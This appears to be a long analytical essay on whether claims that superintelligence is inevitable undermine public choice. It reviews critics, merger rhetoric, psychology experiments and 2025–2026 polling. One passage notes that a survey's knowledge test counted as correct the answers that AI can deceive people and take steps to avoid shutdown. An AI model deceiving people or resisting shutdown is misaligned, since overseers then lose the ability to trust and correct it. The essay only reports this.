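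### From prediction to authority

O'Sullivan begins by noting that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence, such as Altman and Elon Musk, are also building it. Their warnings make them look like reluctant guardians who understand a danger that other people don't. Such a guardian needs what any company wants, which is a lot of money, few rules and the final say.

Calling superintelligence inevitable takes the option of not building it out of the debate. If somebody will build it anyway, the only question left is which builder to trust, and every company can point to a less careful one and describe its own speed as a safety measure. O'Sullivan cites the fear that China will build it first and the complaint that Meta gives its models away without proper safeguards.

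He also thinks the usual dates are convenient. Since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have kept promising human-level AI within a couple of decades, which is soon enough to justify huge investments now but too far off for anyone to have to answer for the promise. In his view the prediction is also self-fulfilling, because it draws money and researchers to AGI and away from other kinds of AI research. The missed dates are a weaker reason for doubt now that AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

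O'Sullivan's main example of where power lies is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board fired Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them all, and Altman soon came back while board members resigned. The board existed partly to restrain the chief executive, and it couldn't. But Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, which is enough to explain its behaviour, so the episode is little evidence either way on whether talk of inevitability played a part.

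### The decisions that get less attention

O'Sullivan also complains that talk of superintelligence crowds out decisions about AI already in use. In Amazon's warehouses, handheld devices set workers' routes and monitor their bathroom breaks. Hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in poorer countries, watch videos of abuse all day to train AI systems to filter out such material. Police use facial recognition to identify protesters. He argues that governments could deal with all of this through ordinary laws, but that such laws seem trivial when the debate is about the fate of humanity.

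His evidence for this is thin. He cites President Biden's executive order on AI, Britain's taskforce on the most advanced models, and the European Union's AI Act, and says that political attention in all three places centres on future systems. But he acknowledges that Biden's order also covered civil rights and labour, and that the EU's law regulates present harms too. By the time he wrote, Trump had revoked Biden's order, ending both its duties on the most powerful models and its provisions on discrimination. Both kinds of rule had the same opponents, which suggests that neither had crowded out the other, though that can happen when legislators have limited time.

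O'Sullivan is more convincing about who should decide. He writes that citizens can decide whether the police should use software to predict crime without knowing how engineers train it, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines. He would give citizens' assemblies real authority over such questions, make developers show that a system is safe before they release it, and seek international limits on the most dangerous research. People would still need experts to tell them whether a system had passed its safety tests, but not to tell them how much risk is worth taking.

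### Promises that nobody can check yet

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) tries to explain how a vague promise can hold investors' attention for so long, which O'Sullivan doesn't cover in much detail. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but what Belsunces Gonçalves calls deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so hardly anyone can check the promise now. AGI is also such a loose term that its promoters can pretend they were promising something else, which the makers of a new kind of insulin couldn't do if the drug didn't work.

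Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine kinds of uncertainty. Four are about AGI itself: what it is, what it would be for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five are about its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. He argues that companies and investors benefit from keeping these questions open, because the prospect of AGI arriving soon is a reason for investors to hurry and governments to stay out of the way, while a distant arrival means nobody needs to show results yet. In April 2025 investors led by SoftBank agreed to put up to $40 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $300 billion, although researchers still disagreed about what AGI meant. OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly settled on a financial definition, under which AGI would arrive when it had generated at least $100 billion in profits.

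The same uncertainty can affect laws. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that AI could prevent so many deaths that slowing it down would be "a form of murder". Nobody can yet count the lives that future AI would save, but once people accept the claim, anyone who proposes a safety rule has to justify the deaths it would supposedly cause.

This is a plausible account of how the promise works, but Belsunces Gonçalves analyses what AI leaders said and doesn't trace any investment or law to their statements. He also exaggerates how hard the promises are to check. In 2011, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg estimated a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, which is only two years away. Altman's forecast that AI would produce new insights in 2026 has already come true. Belsunces Gonçalves's point applies better to promises such as OpenAI's hope that AGI will "elevate humanity", which has no date or test.

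### The same argument in two company mergers

Executives were using inevitability to defend their decisions long before the current AI boom. In 1992 Stanley Deetz, who studies organisational communication, described "discursive closure", ways of talking that suppress a disagreement before people can have it. Leonardi and Jackson (2004), in *Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers*, used the idea to study nearly 250 news articles, along with speeches and press releases, about two mergers around 2000.

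In one, Qwest, a five-year-old internet company, bought the telephone company US West in a $40 billion deal. In the other, AOL bought the media company Time Warner. Critics worried about lost competition and clashing cultures, and the executives answered by talking about technology. A Qwest board member said of fibre optics, "We can't do anything to change it." AOL and Time Warner said that televisions, computers and telephones were merging anyway, so it made sense for the companies to merge too. Leonardi and Jackson call this a curious argument, because the change was supposedly inevitable yet needed the merger. Mechanize has the same difficulty, because it calls the change it works towards inevitable but advertises for engineers to accelerate it.

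Deetz described six ways to close a discussion, and Leonardi and Jackson found all of them in the mergers. The AI examples in the table are more recent.

| Way of closing a discussion | In the mergers | In the debate about AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Disqualification:** only some people get to speak with authority | A few senior executives did nearly all the public talking | Most witnesses at the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024 represented the technology industry |
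| **Naturalization:** people's choices look like nature | Qwest described the internet as something that grows by itself | Mechanize compares history to water running downhill |
| **Neutralization:** value judgements look like facts | AOL and Time Warner presented their merger as part of a predetermined trend | Altman infers the timing of superintelligence from a curve |
| **Topical avoidance:** awkward subjects never come up | Qwest avoided US West's bad reputation for service | Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" never asks whether anyone should build superintelligence |
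| **Legitimation:** a decision borrows the appeal of a popular value | Time Warner's chief executive called the internet "the technology of human freedom" | OpenAI presents its policy requests as a defence of freedom |
| **Pacification:** a discussion turns to things that nobody present can change | Executives answered worries about competition by describing unstoppable technological change | Companies answer calls for safety rules by talking about what China will do |

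AI examples of all six are easy to find but don't prove much, because almost any campaign, including one to ban superintelligence, would leave out awkward subjects and appeal to popular values. Leonardi and Jackson also studied only what executives and analysts said in public. They didn't measure whether those statements persuaded regulators or customers, or compare these mergers with any that failed.

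The executives were broadly right about the technology, since people now watch television over the internet. But it didn't follow that AOL had to own Time Warner, and the two companies separated in 2009. The correct forecast had obscured the fact that people could have rejected the merger. Similarly, someone could be right that superintelligence is coming and still be wrong that a particular company should build it, or build it now.

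Shoshana Zuboff, a scholar of business and technology, calls this way of thinking "inevitabilism". In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she applies the word to companies that present collecting data about everyone as inevitable. The blogger jodi7768, in *The inevitability fetish*, separates three claims that people tend to treat as one: that nobody can stop AI, that nobody should stop it, and that everybody should build it as fast as possible. The first claim doesn't imply the other two. Nobody can stop death, for example, but people still postpone it, and hardly anyone thinks they should hurry it along.

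### Whether people come to like what they expect

O'Sullivan thinks talk of inevitability produces "learned helplessness", a sense that ordinary people can't influence technology. Psychologists have tested the related idea that people start to like an outcome more when they think it will happen.

For the first experiment in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002), Kay, Jimenez and Jost surveyed 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University in the week before the American presidential election of November 2000. Each person received one of five versions of the survey, which opened with different expert forecasts, ranging from a 51%–43% win for Al Gore to an equally large win for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be for them, on a scale from 1 to 9.

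Republicans liked the idea of either Bush or Gore as president more when that candidate seemed more likely to win. Democrats did too, but the effect was weaker for Bush and just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People who supported neither party showed no clear change. The difference between Republicans and Democrats remained far larger than the effect of any forecast.

In the second experiment, 203 Stanford students read that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees. The change was either an increase or a decrease, and either very large or very small. Students found a very large increase less undesirable when it seemed more likely (the "sweet lemon" effect), and a very large decrease less desirable when it seemed less likely ("sour grapes"). The likelihood of a very small change made no difference. People seem to adjust their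 wishes to the odds only when they care about the outcome.

Ten years later, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) found a limit in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*. They told 76 students that experts recommended lower speed limits in cities. One group read nothing else. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students told the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably, and students told it was only probable viewed them less favourably. Both effects came from the students who drove most often.

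In another experiment, 258 Americans read about the dangers of using a phone while driving, and most of them also read about a ban, either in the United States or in India. When an American ban was certain, people said using a phone while driving mattered less to them. When officials might still reject the ban, people said doing so mattered more, even if the chance of rejection was "quite small". A ban in India had neither effect. So a restriction can provoke resistance when it is almost certain, but people accept it when it is completely certain.

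This is hard to reconcile with the tuition experiment, where students found a large increase more acceptable when it was 80% likely than when it was 20% likely. Part of the explanation may be that Kay and colleagues had no comparison group without a forecast. Their students may have resented the increase at every probability, though less as it became more likely. But Laurin and colleagues found no real difference between reactions to a very likely ban and a somewhat likely one, so this doesn't fully resolve the conflict.

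Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, studied how people respond when a real change takes effect. When San Francisco banned the sale of plastic water bottles in 2014, she surveyed 29 residents the day before and 50 in the following week, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. Those surveyed afterwards viewed the ban more favourably, but the two groups were small and made up of different people.

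The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes Laurin's other two studies, which followed the same people over time. Smokers in Ontario reported where they smoked before a law banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. After the law took effect, they remembered smoking less in those places than they had originally reported. Smokers whom Laurin asked again just before the law took effect gave much the same answers as they had the first time.

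She also surveyed Americans twice before Donald Trump's first inauguration and once in the three days after it. Their attitudes to his presidency improved, even among people who had wanted another candidate. This is probably the best evidence of the three studies, because Laurin registered her plan for it in advance, which makes it harder to select a favorable result afterwards.

Laurin concludes that polls taken before a change overestimate how much opposition will remain afterwards. A company could use this to dismiss polls showing opposition to superintelligence, by arguing that people will get used to it. But the Statement on Superintelligence asks for public support before anyone builds it. If people tend to approve of whatever they cannot change, their approval after superintelligence is built is poor evidence that they would have agreed beforehand.

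### How far the experiments apply to AI

Each of the three papers found its effect in more than one setting, but Kay or Laurin worked on all of them, and direct repeats of the 2002 and 2012 experiments by independent teams are hard to find. Replications of related research also give reason for caution about these findings, though they did not test whether people come to like what they expect. FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, an entry in a database of replications, records that a Japanese team failed in 2026 to reproduce a 2005 study by Kay and others about how people defend the society they live in. One of the theories Kay and colleagues built on is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Several laboratories repeated a 1983 experiment on it, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab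 Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* presents the results as a challenge to the theory.

Even if the findings are solid, superintelligence differs from a speed limit, which has a date and which a government can make certain. Nobody can make superintelligence certain, and experts openly disagree about when or whether it will arrive. The 2012 experiments suggest that people who see it as a threat to their freedom would resist it more if they heard it was "very likely", and would accept it only if they heard it was completely certain. If so, Amodei's change of mind in September would be important for a reason he didn't mention, because people who hear the head of an AI company say that the industry can slow down have less reason to think the outcome is fixed. Laurin and colleagues speculated that people in the Middle East in 2011 may similarly have stopped thinking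 of their own regimes as permanent after seeing those in other countries fall.

They also doubted that people would rationalize everything, and gave the example of a government announcing that it would arrange all marriages. A technology that its developers say could kill everyone may be just as hard to get used to. The effect also varies between issues. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, support for abortion rights in the United States rose in the year after Roe v. Wade, while the Supreme Court's decision to legalise same-sex marriage changed attitudes less.

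More importantly, these experiments mostly measured what people liked, while O'Sullivan worries that people will give up. Someone can hate the idea of superintelligence and still decide that writing to a senator is pointless. None of the three papers tested this. His charge could therefore be right even if the experiments are wrong, but it would then have much less evidence behind it.

### When a forecast is honest

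A discouraging forecast can still be true, so calling it manipulative doesn't refute it. A doctor who tells a patient that a disease is incurable takes away hope but gives the patient a chance to prepare. If Barnett and colleagues are right that nobody can prevent full automation, people who spend ten years trying to prevent it will lose time they could have spent deciding who should own the machines.

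The comparison with the doctor is imperfect because a forecast of superintelligence may be self-fulfilling, while describing a disease doesn't make it spread faster. A forecaster can deal with this by stating the conditions. "Companies will probably build superintelligence by 2035 unless governments stop them" gives people as much information about the technology as "superintelligence is inevitable", and it leaves the decision open. The second statement includes a further prediction, that governments won't or can't stop it, which needs its own evidence. Mechanize's founders try to provide some, but Altman's remark that "we are past the event horizon" offers none.

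O'Sullivan goes further and says that talk of superintelligence does "very intentional political work". He shows who gains from it but doesn't show what anyone intended. Amodei's change is some evidence against this view, because he gave up a claim about slowing down that had been useful to his company. The critics don't need to prove bad faith, though. Leonardi and Jackson argue that a story about inevitable technology can close off discussion whether or not it is true, and it could do so even if the person telling it is sincere.

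### Doubts about whether superintelligence is possible

Some critics also think nobody can build these systems. Belsunces Gonçalves writes in one place that AGI is "not technically feasible", but elsewhere he says only that experts disagree. O'Sullivan compares much of the early theory of superintelligence to medieval theology, brilliant but disconnected from the AI that engineers were building.

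Whether superintelligence is possible and whether the public should decide about it are separate questions. O'Sullivan agrees, arguing that who holds power over technology is a political choice whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. But his complaint that superintelligence distracts governments from real problems depends on whether it is feasible. If it could arrive in a few years and might escape human control, the time governments spend on it isn't a distraction. If it were impossible, companies couldn't take away the public's choice about whether to build it, because there would be no such choice, but they could still waste a great deal of money and get bad laws passed.

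AI's recent results in mathematics have also weakened doubts about whether the technology will work. That strengthens the critics' charge, because who decides about a technology matters more if it might work.

### People who say it is coming in order to stop it

Many of the people who insist that superintelligence is close want governments to prevent it. Belsunces Gonçalves treats them as part of the hype. His examples include the 2023 letter calling for a pause and a Time article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, called for a complete shutdown. O'Sullivan argues that wealthy donors from the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, spread the fear of superintelligence through universities and governments.

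But saying that superintelligence is close is different from saying that it will happen whatever anyone does. A warning can also prompt people to act, as when a town evacuates before a flood. The Statement on Superintelligence appeared seven weeks before O'Sullivan's essay, and its signatories asked whether anyone should build superintelligence, the question he says people stop asking. Some of his own proposals, such as proof of safety before release and international limits on dangerous research, are close to what safety advocates want.

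He has a point about side effects. Officials who believe humanity's survival is at stake may feel justified in meeting secretly with a few companies and leaving the public out. Investors may also take a warning that AI could overpower humanity as a promise that the product will be good. Neither essay measures how often these effects occur or compares that with how often warnings lead to new rules.

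### What democracies have still been able to do

Legislators still treat AI as something they can regulate. The EU passed its AI Act, California passed a safety law in 2025, and the US Senate voted 99–1 to let states keep regulating AI. These votes are evidence against the claim that the industry's messages have already put AI beyond democratic control.

These laws do, however, take the building of powerful AI for granted. A law that makes a company publish its safety plans sets some terms for its work but lets it decide whether to go ahead. This fits a weaker version of the charge, in which people can still argue about the terms but no longer seriously discuss whether to build superintelligence. But legislators may also have other reasons for not going further. They may want the benefits, fear China, or think superintelligence is too far away to need a law. Nobody has shown how much of their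 caution comes from believing that superintelligence is inevitable.

### What the charge predicts

If the critics are right, people who think superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does should be more willing to accept it than people who think it can be stopped. They might have come to like the idea, as the psychology experiments suggest. Or they might dislike it as much as everyone else but see no point in supporting a ban, which is closer to O'Sullivan's view. A survey would miss this second group if its only question was whether people liked superintelligence.

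Even a clear link between expecting superintelligence and accepting it wouldn't prove that the expectation led to the acceptance, because people also tend to expect what they want. Kay and colleagues cite a study of the 1980 presidential election that found a correlation of 0.51 between preferring a candidate and expecting him to win, where 1 would be a perfect match. They point out that the correlation can't show which came first. Fear could also hide such an effect, since some of the people most determined to stop superintelligence expect it soonest.

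An experiment would avoid both problems. Researchers could randomly assign people to be told either that superintelligence is inevitable or that governments can still prevent it, then ask whether they would support a ban. If support were equal in both groups, the critics would have to explain how these messages close off public choice without making people less willing to support a ban.

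## What polls show about expectation, benefits and competition with China

The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey that covered the inevitability, abundance and race claims together, so it provides a first check on the critics' predictions. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute published the results three days before it released the Statement on Superintelligence.

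Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) defines "superhuman AI" as AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. Of those surveyed, 67% expected somebody to develop it, 23% expected technical obstacles or the government to prevent it, and the rest weren't sure.

People also rated possible reasons for building it, and 66% called creating abundance and eliminating scarcity a good reason, while 13% called it a bad one. For competing with other countries, the figures were 59% and 19%.

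Even so, 64% didn't want anyone to build superhuman AI under present conditions. That includes 30% who thought nobody should ever build it. The rest wanted confirmation first that people could control it and make it safe. Only 16% were content for companies to develop it through their normal business or as fast as possible. Bryson Gillette classed another 16% as ambiguous.

Many people must therefore have accepted one of the industry's claims and still objected. If 67% expect superhuman AI and 64% don't want anyone to build it under present conditions, at least 31% hold both views, because the figures add up to 131%. By the same arithmetic, at least 30% object despite thinking abundance is a good reason to build it, and at least 23% object despite thinking competition is a good reason.

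### Whether people who expect it accept it

Bryson Gillette gave all its respondents a 16-question test on what AI can already do. Between high and low scorers, the group that expected superhuman AI more also objected to it more. If people come to accept what they expect, that group should have objected less.

| Score on the test | Expect superhuman AI | Abundance is a good reason | Competition is a good reason | Want it never, or only once it's safe |
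|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High** (24% of people) | 77% | 71% | 65% | 72% |
| **Moderate** (61%) | 66% | 67% | 58% | 64% |
| **Low** (15%) | 54% | 54% | 53% | 49% |

High scorers were the most receptive to all three claims and the most opposed to building superhuman AI under present conditions. They were also more likely to want strong regulation. Low scorers may have had fewer firm opinions, which would lower every figure in their row, but that can't fully explain the difference, because 23% of them were content with development as it is, compared with 13% of high scorers.

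People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert had very different opinions from people who did well on the test. Only 59% of the self-rated group expected superhuman AI, and 36% thought something would prevent it, yet they were unusually likely to be content with its development. People who did well on the test were more cautious. By either measure of knowledge, the people most likely to expect superhuman AI were not the most eager to build it.

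That counts against the simplest version of the critics' charge, that people who expect superintelligence learn to like it, but it isn't conclusive. Two of the test questions were whether AI can deceive people and whether it can take steps to avoid a shutdown, and the right answer to both was yes. People who know this have a reason to worry, so a high score partly measures awareness of the dangers. High scorers were also better educated and older, with 47% aged 55 or over, and older people were more opposed in general.

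A comparison between groups can also hide differences within them. Among people who know the same amount about AI, those who expect superhuman AI might still be more willing to accept it. Bryson Gillette's slides break the answers down by knowledge, party, age and income, but not by what people expected, so we can't tell how many of the 16% who were content expected superhuman AI.

People can also expect superhuman AI without believing that nobody can stop it. A voter may expect it because Congress seems unlikely to act, and be angry with Congress for not acting. Bryson Gillette asked people what they thought would happen, so its poll doesn't show how many believed that superhuman AI was impossible to stop.

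### The sponsor, the wording and the "95%"

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban and had good reason to want many objectors, and the survey's wording might have helped produce them. Before the questions on superhuman AI, people read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build it and that many researchers thought it could arrive within months or even weeks of expert-level AI, the survey's name for AI as good as skilled professionals. They also read that supporters promise "enormous benefits" and critics warn of "extreme risks". That last part is balanced, but the rest makes superhuman AI seem close and alarming, which could have raised the share who expected it as well as the share who objected.

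Respondents could also support several conflicting policies. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) emphasises that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. But regulating AI like software was also among the three most popular approaches. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavy regulation, so at least a few must have supported both. The figures are therefore much better evidence of which policies people find acceptable than of which one they would choose.

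The slides include results that are awkward for the institute, such as the finding that a majority thought each benefit was a good reason to build superhuman AI. The institute also concedes in its summary that the main reasons people gave in favour were solving big problems and creating abundance.

Its president, Max Tegmark, was less careful when he said, in the announcement that Hardin reproduces, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted from 100% the 5% who wanted companies to develop superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". But the other 95% include about 11% who were content for companies to develop it through their normal business, the 16% whose views were ambiguous, and people who weren't sure.

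Tegmark has a point in a narrow sense, since someone can want companies to build superintelligence without wanting them to race. But people who aren't sure what they want haven't rejected anything, and not wanting a race is very different from wanting a ban. The institute also describes the 5% as supporters of the status quo, but ordinary commercial development is arguably the status quo too, which would bring its supporters to 16%. The survey's actual measure of opposition is the 64%, which is still four times the 16%.

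### Wanting abundance and doubting the promise

Two thirds of Americans called abundance a good reason to build superhuman AI, but they may not expect to share in it. In March 2026 Blue Rose Research, which tests political messages, asked people how far they trusted leaders in government and technology who say that AI will create economic productivity that benefits everyone. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 36% trusted these leaders and 56% distrusted them. Only 26% trusted leaders who promised that AI wouldn't cause widespread job losses, and 67% didn't.

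The two surveys are compatible, because someone can think that ending scarcity would be wonderful and still doubt that the people promising it will share the benefits. Altman's essay is weakest on whether those people will share.

People also seem to like the benefits of AI more when they don't come with superintelligence. In the 2025 survey, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to build expert-level AI, while only 58% thought "ending disease, aging, and death" was a good reason to build superhuman AI. The wording explains part of this gap, since some people may not want to end death. But about as many people thought competing with other countries was a good reason to build superhuman AI as expert-level AI, and Bryson Gillette worded that reason the same way for both. When Blue Rose Research asked in January 2026 about AI more intelligent than humans, 69% thought it would be mostly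 harmful to people and 17% mostly beneficial.

Opinions of ordinary AI are more mixed and depend heavily on the question. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, and 42% expected a negative one. But Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found in early October that 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably. More people used AI every week than viewed it favourably, and many hoped it would lead to medical innovations. A company could reasonably take some comfort from this, though liking a chatbot doesn't imply support for superintelligence.

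### The alarm of autumn 2026

Several pollsters asked about the subject again in September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown. Public First, a London polling firm and not the American super PAC network of the same name, surveyed 2,064 adults online for the Politico Poll between 13 and 15 September, starting the day after Amodei's essay appeared.

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of respondents saw the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity as "almost certain", 20% as significant and 26% as moderate, a total of 63%. Asked what developers should do, 48% said that AI was already "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue because more advanced AI could bring significant benefits. More respondents therefore chose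 reducing the risks over pursuing the abundance that the industry promises. This isn't a clean test, though, because people who chose the pause also had to agree that today's AI is good enough.

About half of those surveyed thought AI leaders sincerely believed their warnings that AI could kill everyone, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing, a minority view that O'Sullivan partly shares.

The AP-NORC poll, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, has better methods than most of the others because NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, whereas many online polls rely on people who sign up to answer surveys. NORC questioned 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace.

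The pollsters also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Around half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. People rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between controlling AI and beating China. But if the race claim had convinced most people that everything depends on winning, competing with China would probably have ranked closer to the top.

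Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of respondents thought the government should require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People worried more about other people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm by themselves (33%). Companies could address much of that concern by preventing misuse, without holding back more capable models.

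Bryson Gillette asked about superintelligence again in late September, in a survey of 1,000 registered voters. This time it defined superintelligent AI as "smarter than humans at nearly everything", including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

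This 58% is not comparable with the 64% of a year before, so the lower figure is not evidence that opposition had softened. The earlier figure covered all adults and included those who would accept superhuman AI once it was shown to be safe. The new question had no such condition and asked only about companies. A voter who objects to OpenAI building superintelligence might not object to a government laboratory building it, which is what Aschenbrenner expects to happen.

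These polls all took place during a few weeks of alarming news, so they may have measured opinion at an unusual moment. Navigator Research found that unfavourable views of AI outnumbered favourable ones by nine points in September, but that the two were about equal by early October. But worry about the pace of AI predates that news. In January, Blue Rose Research found that 57% thought AI was moving too fast and 2% too slowly.

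### How the alternatives change the answer

Polls disagree widely about how many Americans want to stop the development of more powerful AI, largely because pollsters offer them different alternatives. In June 2026, for example, the AI Policy Institute, which publishes research and polling in support of AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). In that survey, 63% chose the ban over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safety standards.

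| Poll | Option to stop | Alternative | Share choosing to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban more powerful systems until research proves them safe | No regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Politico Poll, September 2026 | Pause, because AI is already good enough | Continue, because of the benefits | 48% |
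| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop until somebody can evaluate the safety of powerful systems | Three other options, including slowing down | 30% |

In the Quinnipiac poll, another 47% chose to slow down, leaving less than a quarter for all other answers. Most Americans seem to want something between a ban and a free market, but if a poll offers no middle option, they choose the ban.

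The AI Policy Institute also asked people whether they agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 82% did. This policy is very similar to the ban that only 21% of the same voters chose over safety standards. Some of the difference in support is real, because "smarter than humans" covers less AI than "more powerful than today's". But people also tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when they aren't offered an alternative. Mandatory standards might even amount to the same policy if they were so strict that no superintelligence could meet them.

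This is a practical problem for the Statement on Superintelligence, which sets strong public buy-in as a condition. A campaigner could accurately cite 82% support for waiting, and a company could just as accurately say that four in five voters don't choose a ban.

The same survey has a clearer result on OpenAI's request to protect companies from state laws. Only 16% of voters would stop states from regulating AI, while 50% would allow it until Congress acts and 20% would allow it indefinitely.

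### Slowing down when China might not

*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Politico Poll's finding that respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. On a separate question in the same poll, where the only downside of a pause was losing the benefits of AI, respondents favored a pause over continued development by 17 points. People evidently worry more about falling behind other countries than about missing those benefits.

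Other pollsters have found strong support for caution even when they mentioned China, but their questions described the downsides of caution differently. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development, to manage the risks, over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The question did not imply that the United States would fall behind if it developed AI carefully.

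A Napolitan News Service (2026) poll in March stated the possible loss much more explicitly. It asked whether the bigger risk was leaving companies lightly regulated or imposing strict rules that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader". Limited regulation was the bigger worry for 43% of respondents and strict regulation for 33%, a lead of ten points, compared with about sixty in the Fox News poll.

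Blue Rose Research asked whether the government should help workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if this limits tech companies' profits, or give companies incentives to outcompete the rest of the world, even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. Respondents preferred helping workers by 58% to 20%, and those who had voted for Trump in 2024 preferred it by 50% to 24%.

People dislike whichever option comes with an explicit loss, but I doubt that this is the only reason the mention of China matters.

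A slowdown is also worth less to someone who thinks China will keep going. If superintelligence is dangerous no matter who builds it, and China builds it anyway, the United States would lose its lead by slowing down and might still face the danger. Someone equally afraid of AI when answering both Politico questions could therefore reasonably give different answers.

None of these questions included a slowdown that China would join, although restraint by both countries has the best outcome in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's version of the game. Leaving out that option assumes part of the race claim. A voter who rejects a slowdown by America alone might support a joint one.

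*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on surveys by the polling firm Change Research. In April 2026, most registered voters preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead to China. A survey a year earlier found much the same, but most voters in it also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. People want both stricter rules and a lead over China, and a question that makes them choose shows only which of the two matters more to them.

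### How the parties differ

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI (54% versus 34%), according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026. Among all adults, 43% thought so. The gap between age groups was even larger, at 56% of people aged 65 and over and 26% of those under 30.

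Only 12% of respondents told Pew that the United States was more advanced than China in developing AI, while 36% thought China was, 18% thought they were about equal and 33% weren't sure. Anthropic had estimated a month earlier that American models were at least several months ahead. The companies are therefore warning about losing a narrow lead that most of the public doesn't know exists. Republicans were more likely than Democrats, and men more likely than women, to think America was ahead and also to think its leadership was important, so fear of being behind doesn't seem to explain who cares most about leading.

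The parties also differ on the speed of AI development. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 58% of Kamala Harris's voters in the Politico Poll wanted a pause and 28% wanted development to continue. Trump's voters were almost evenly divided, with 44% wanting a pause and 40% wanting development to continue.

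Republicans and Democrats differ much less on whether people should keep control of AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can control it. The largest gap it found between the parties was over restricting exports of AI to adversaries, which 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported. The race claim appeals more to the right, and Republican voters in the Change Research survey were more opposed to regulation than others. Even so, more of them favoured stricter rules than opposed them, even at the risk of losing the lead to China.

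### Fear that doesn't become a priority

O'Sullivan worried that people would give up, not that they would come to like superintelligence. Some polling is at least compatible with that. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but ranked other issues higher.

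Indifference is only one possible explanation. Some of these people may think extinction is likely but far off, some may have ticked a box without quite meaning it, and some may have more immediate worries, such as rent and medical bills. Others may think nobody can prevent extinction, which would give them little reason to make it a priority. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who fears losing work to self-driving trucks, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." None of these pollsters measured how many people feel the same way, so we can't tell resignation from the other explanations.

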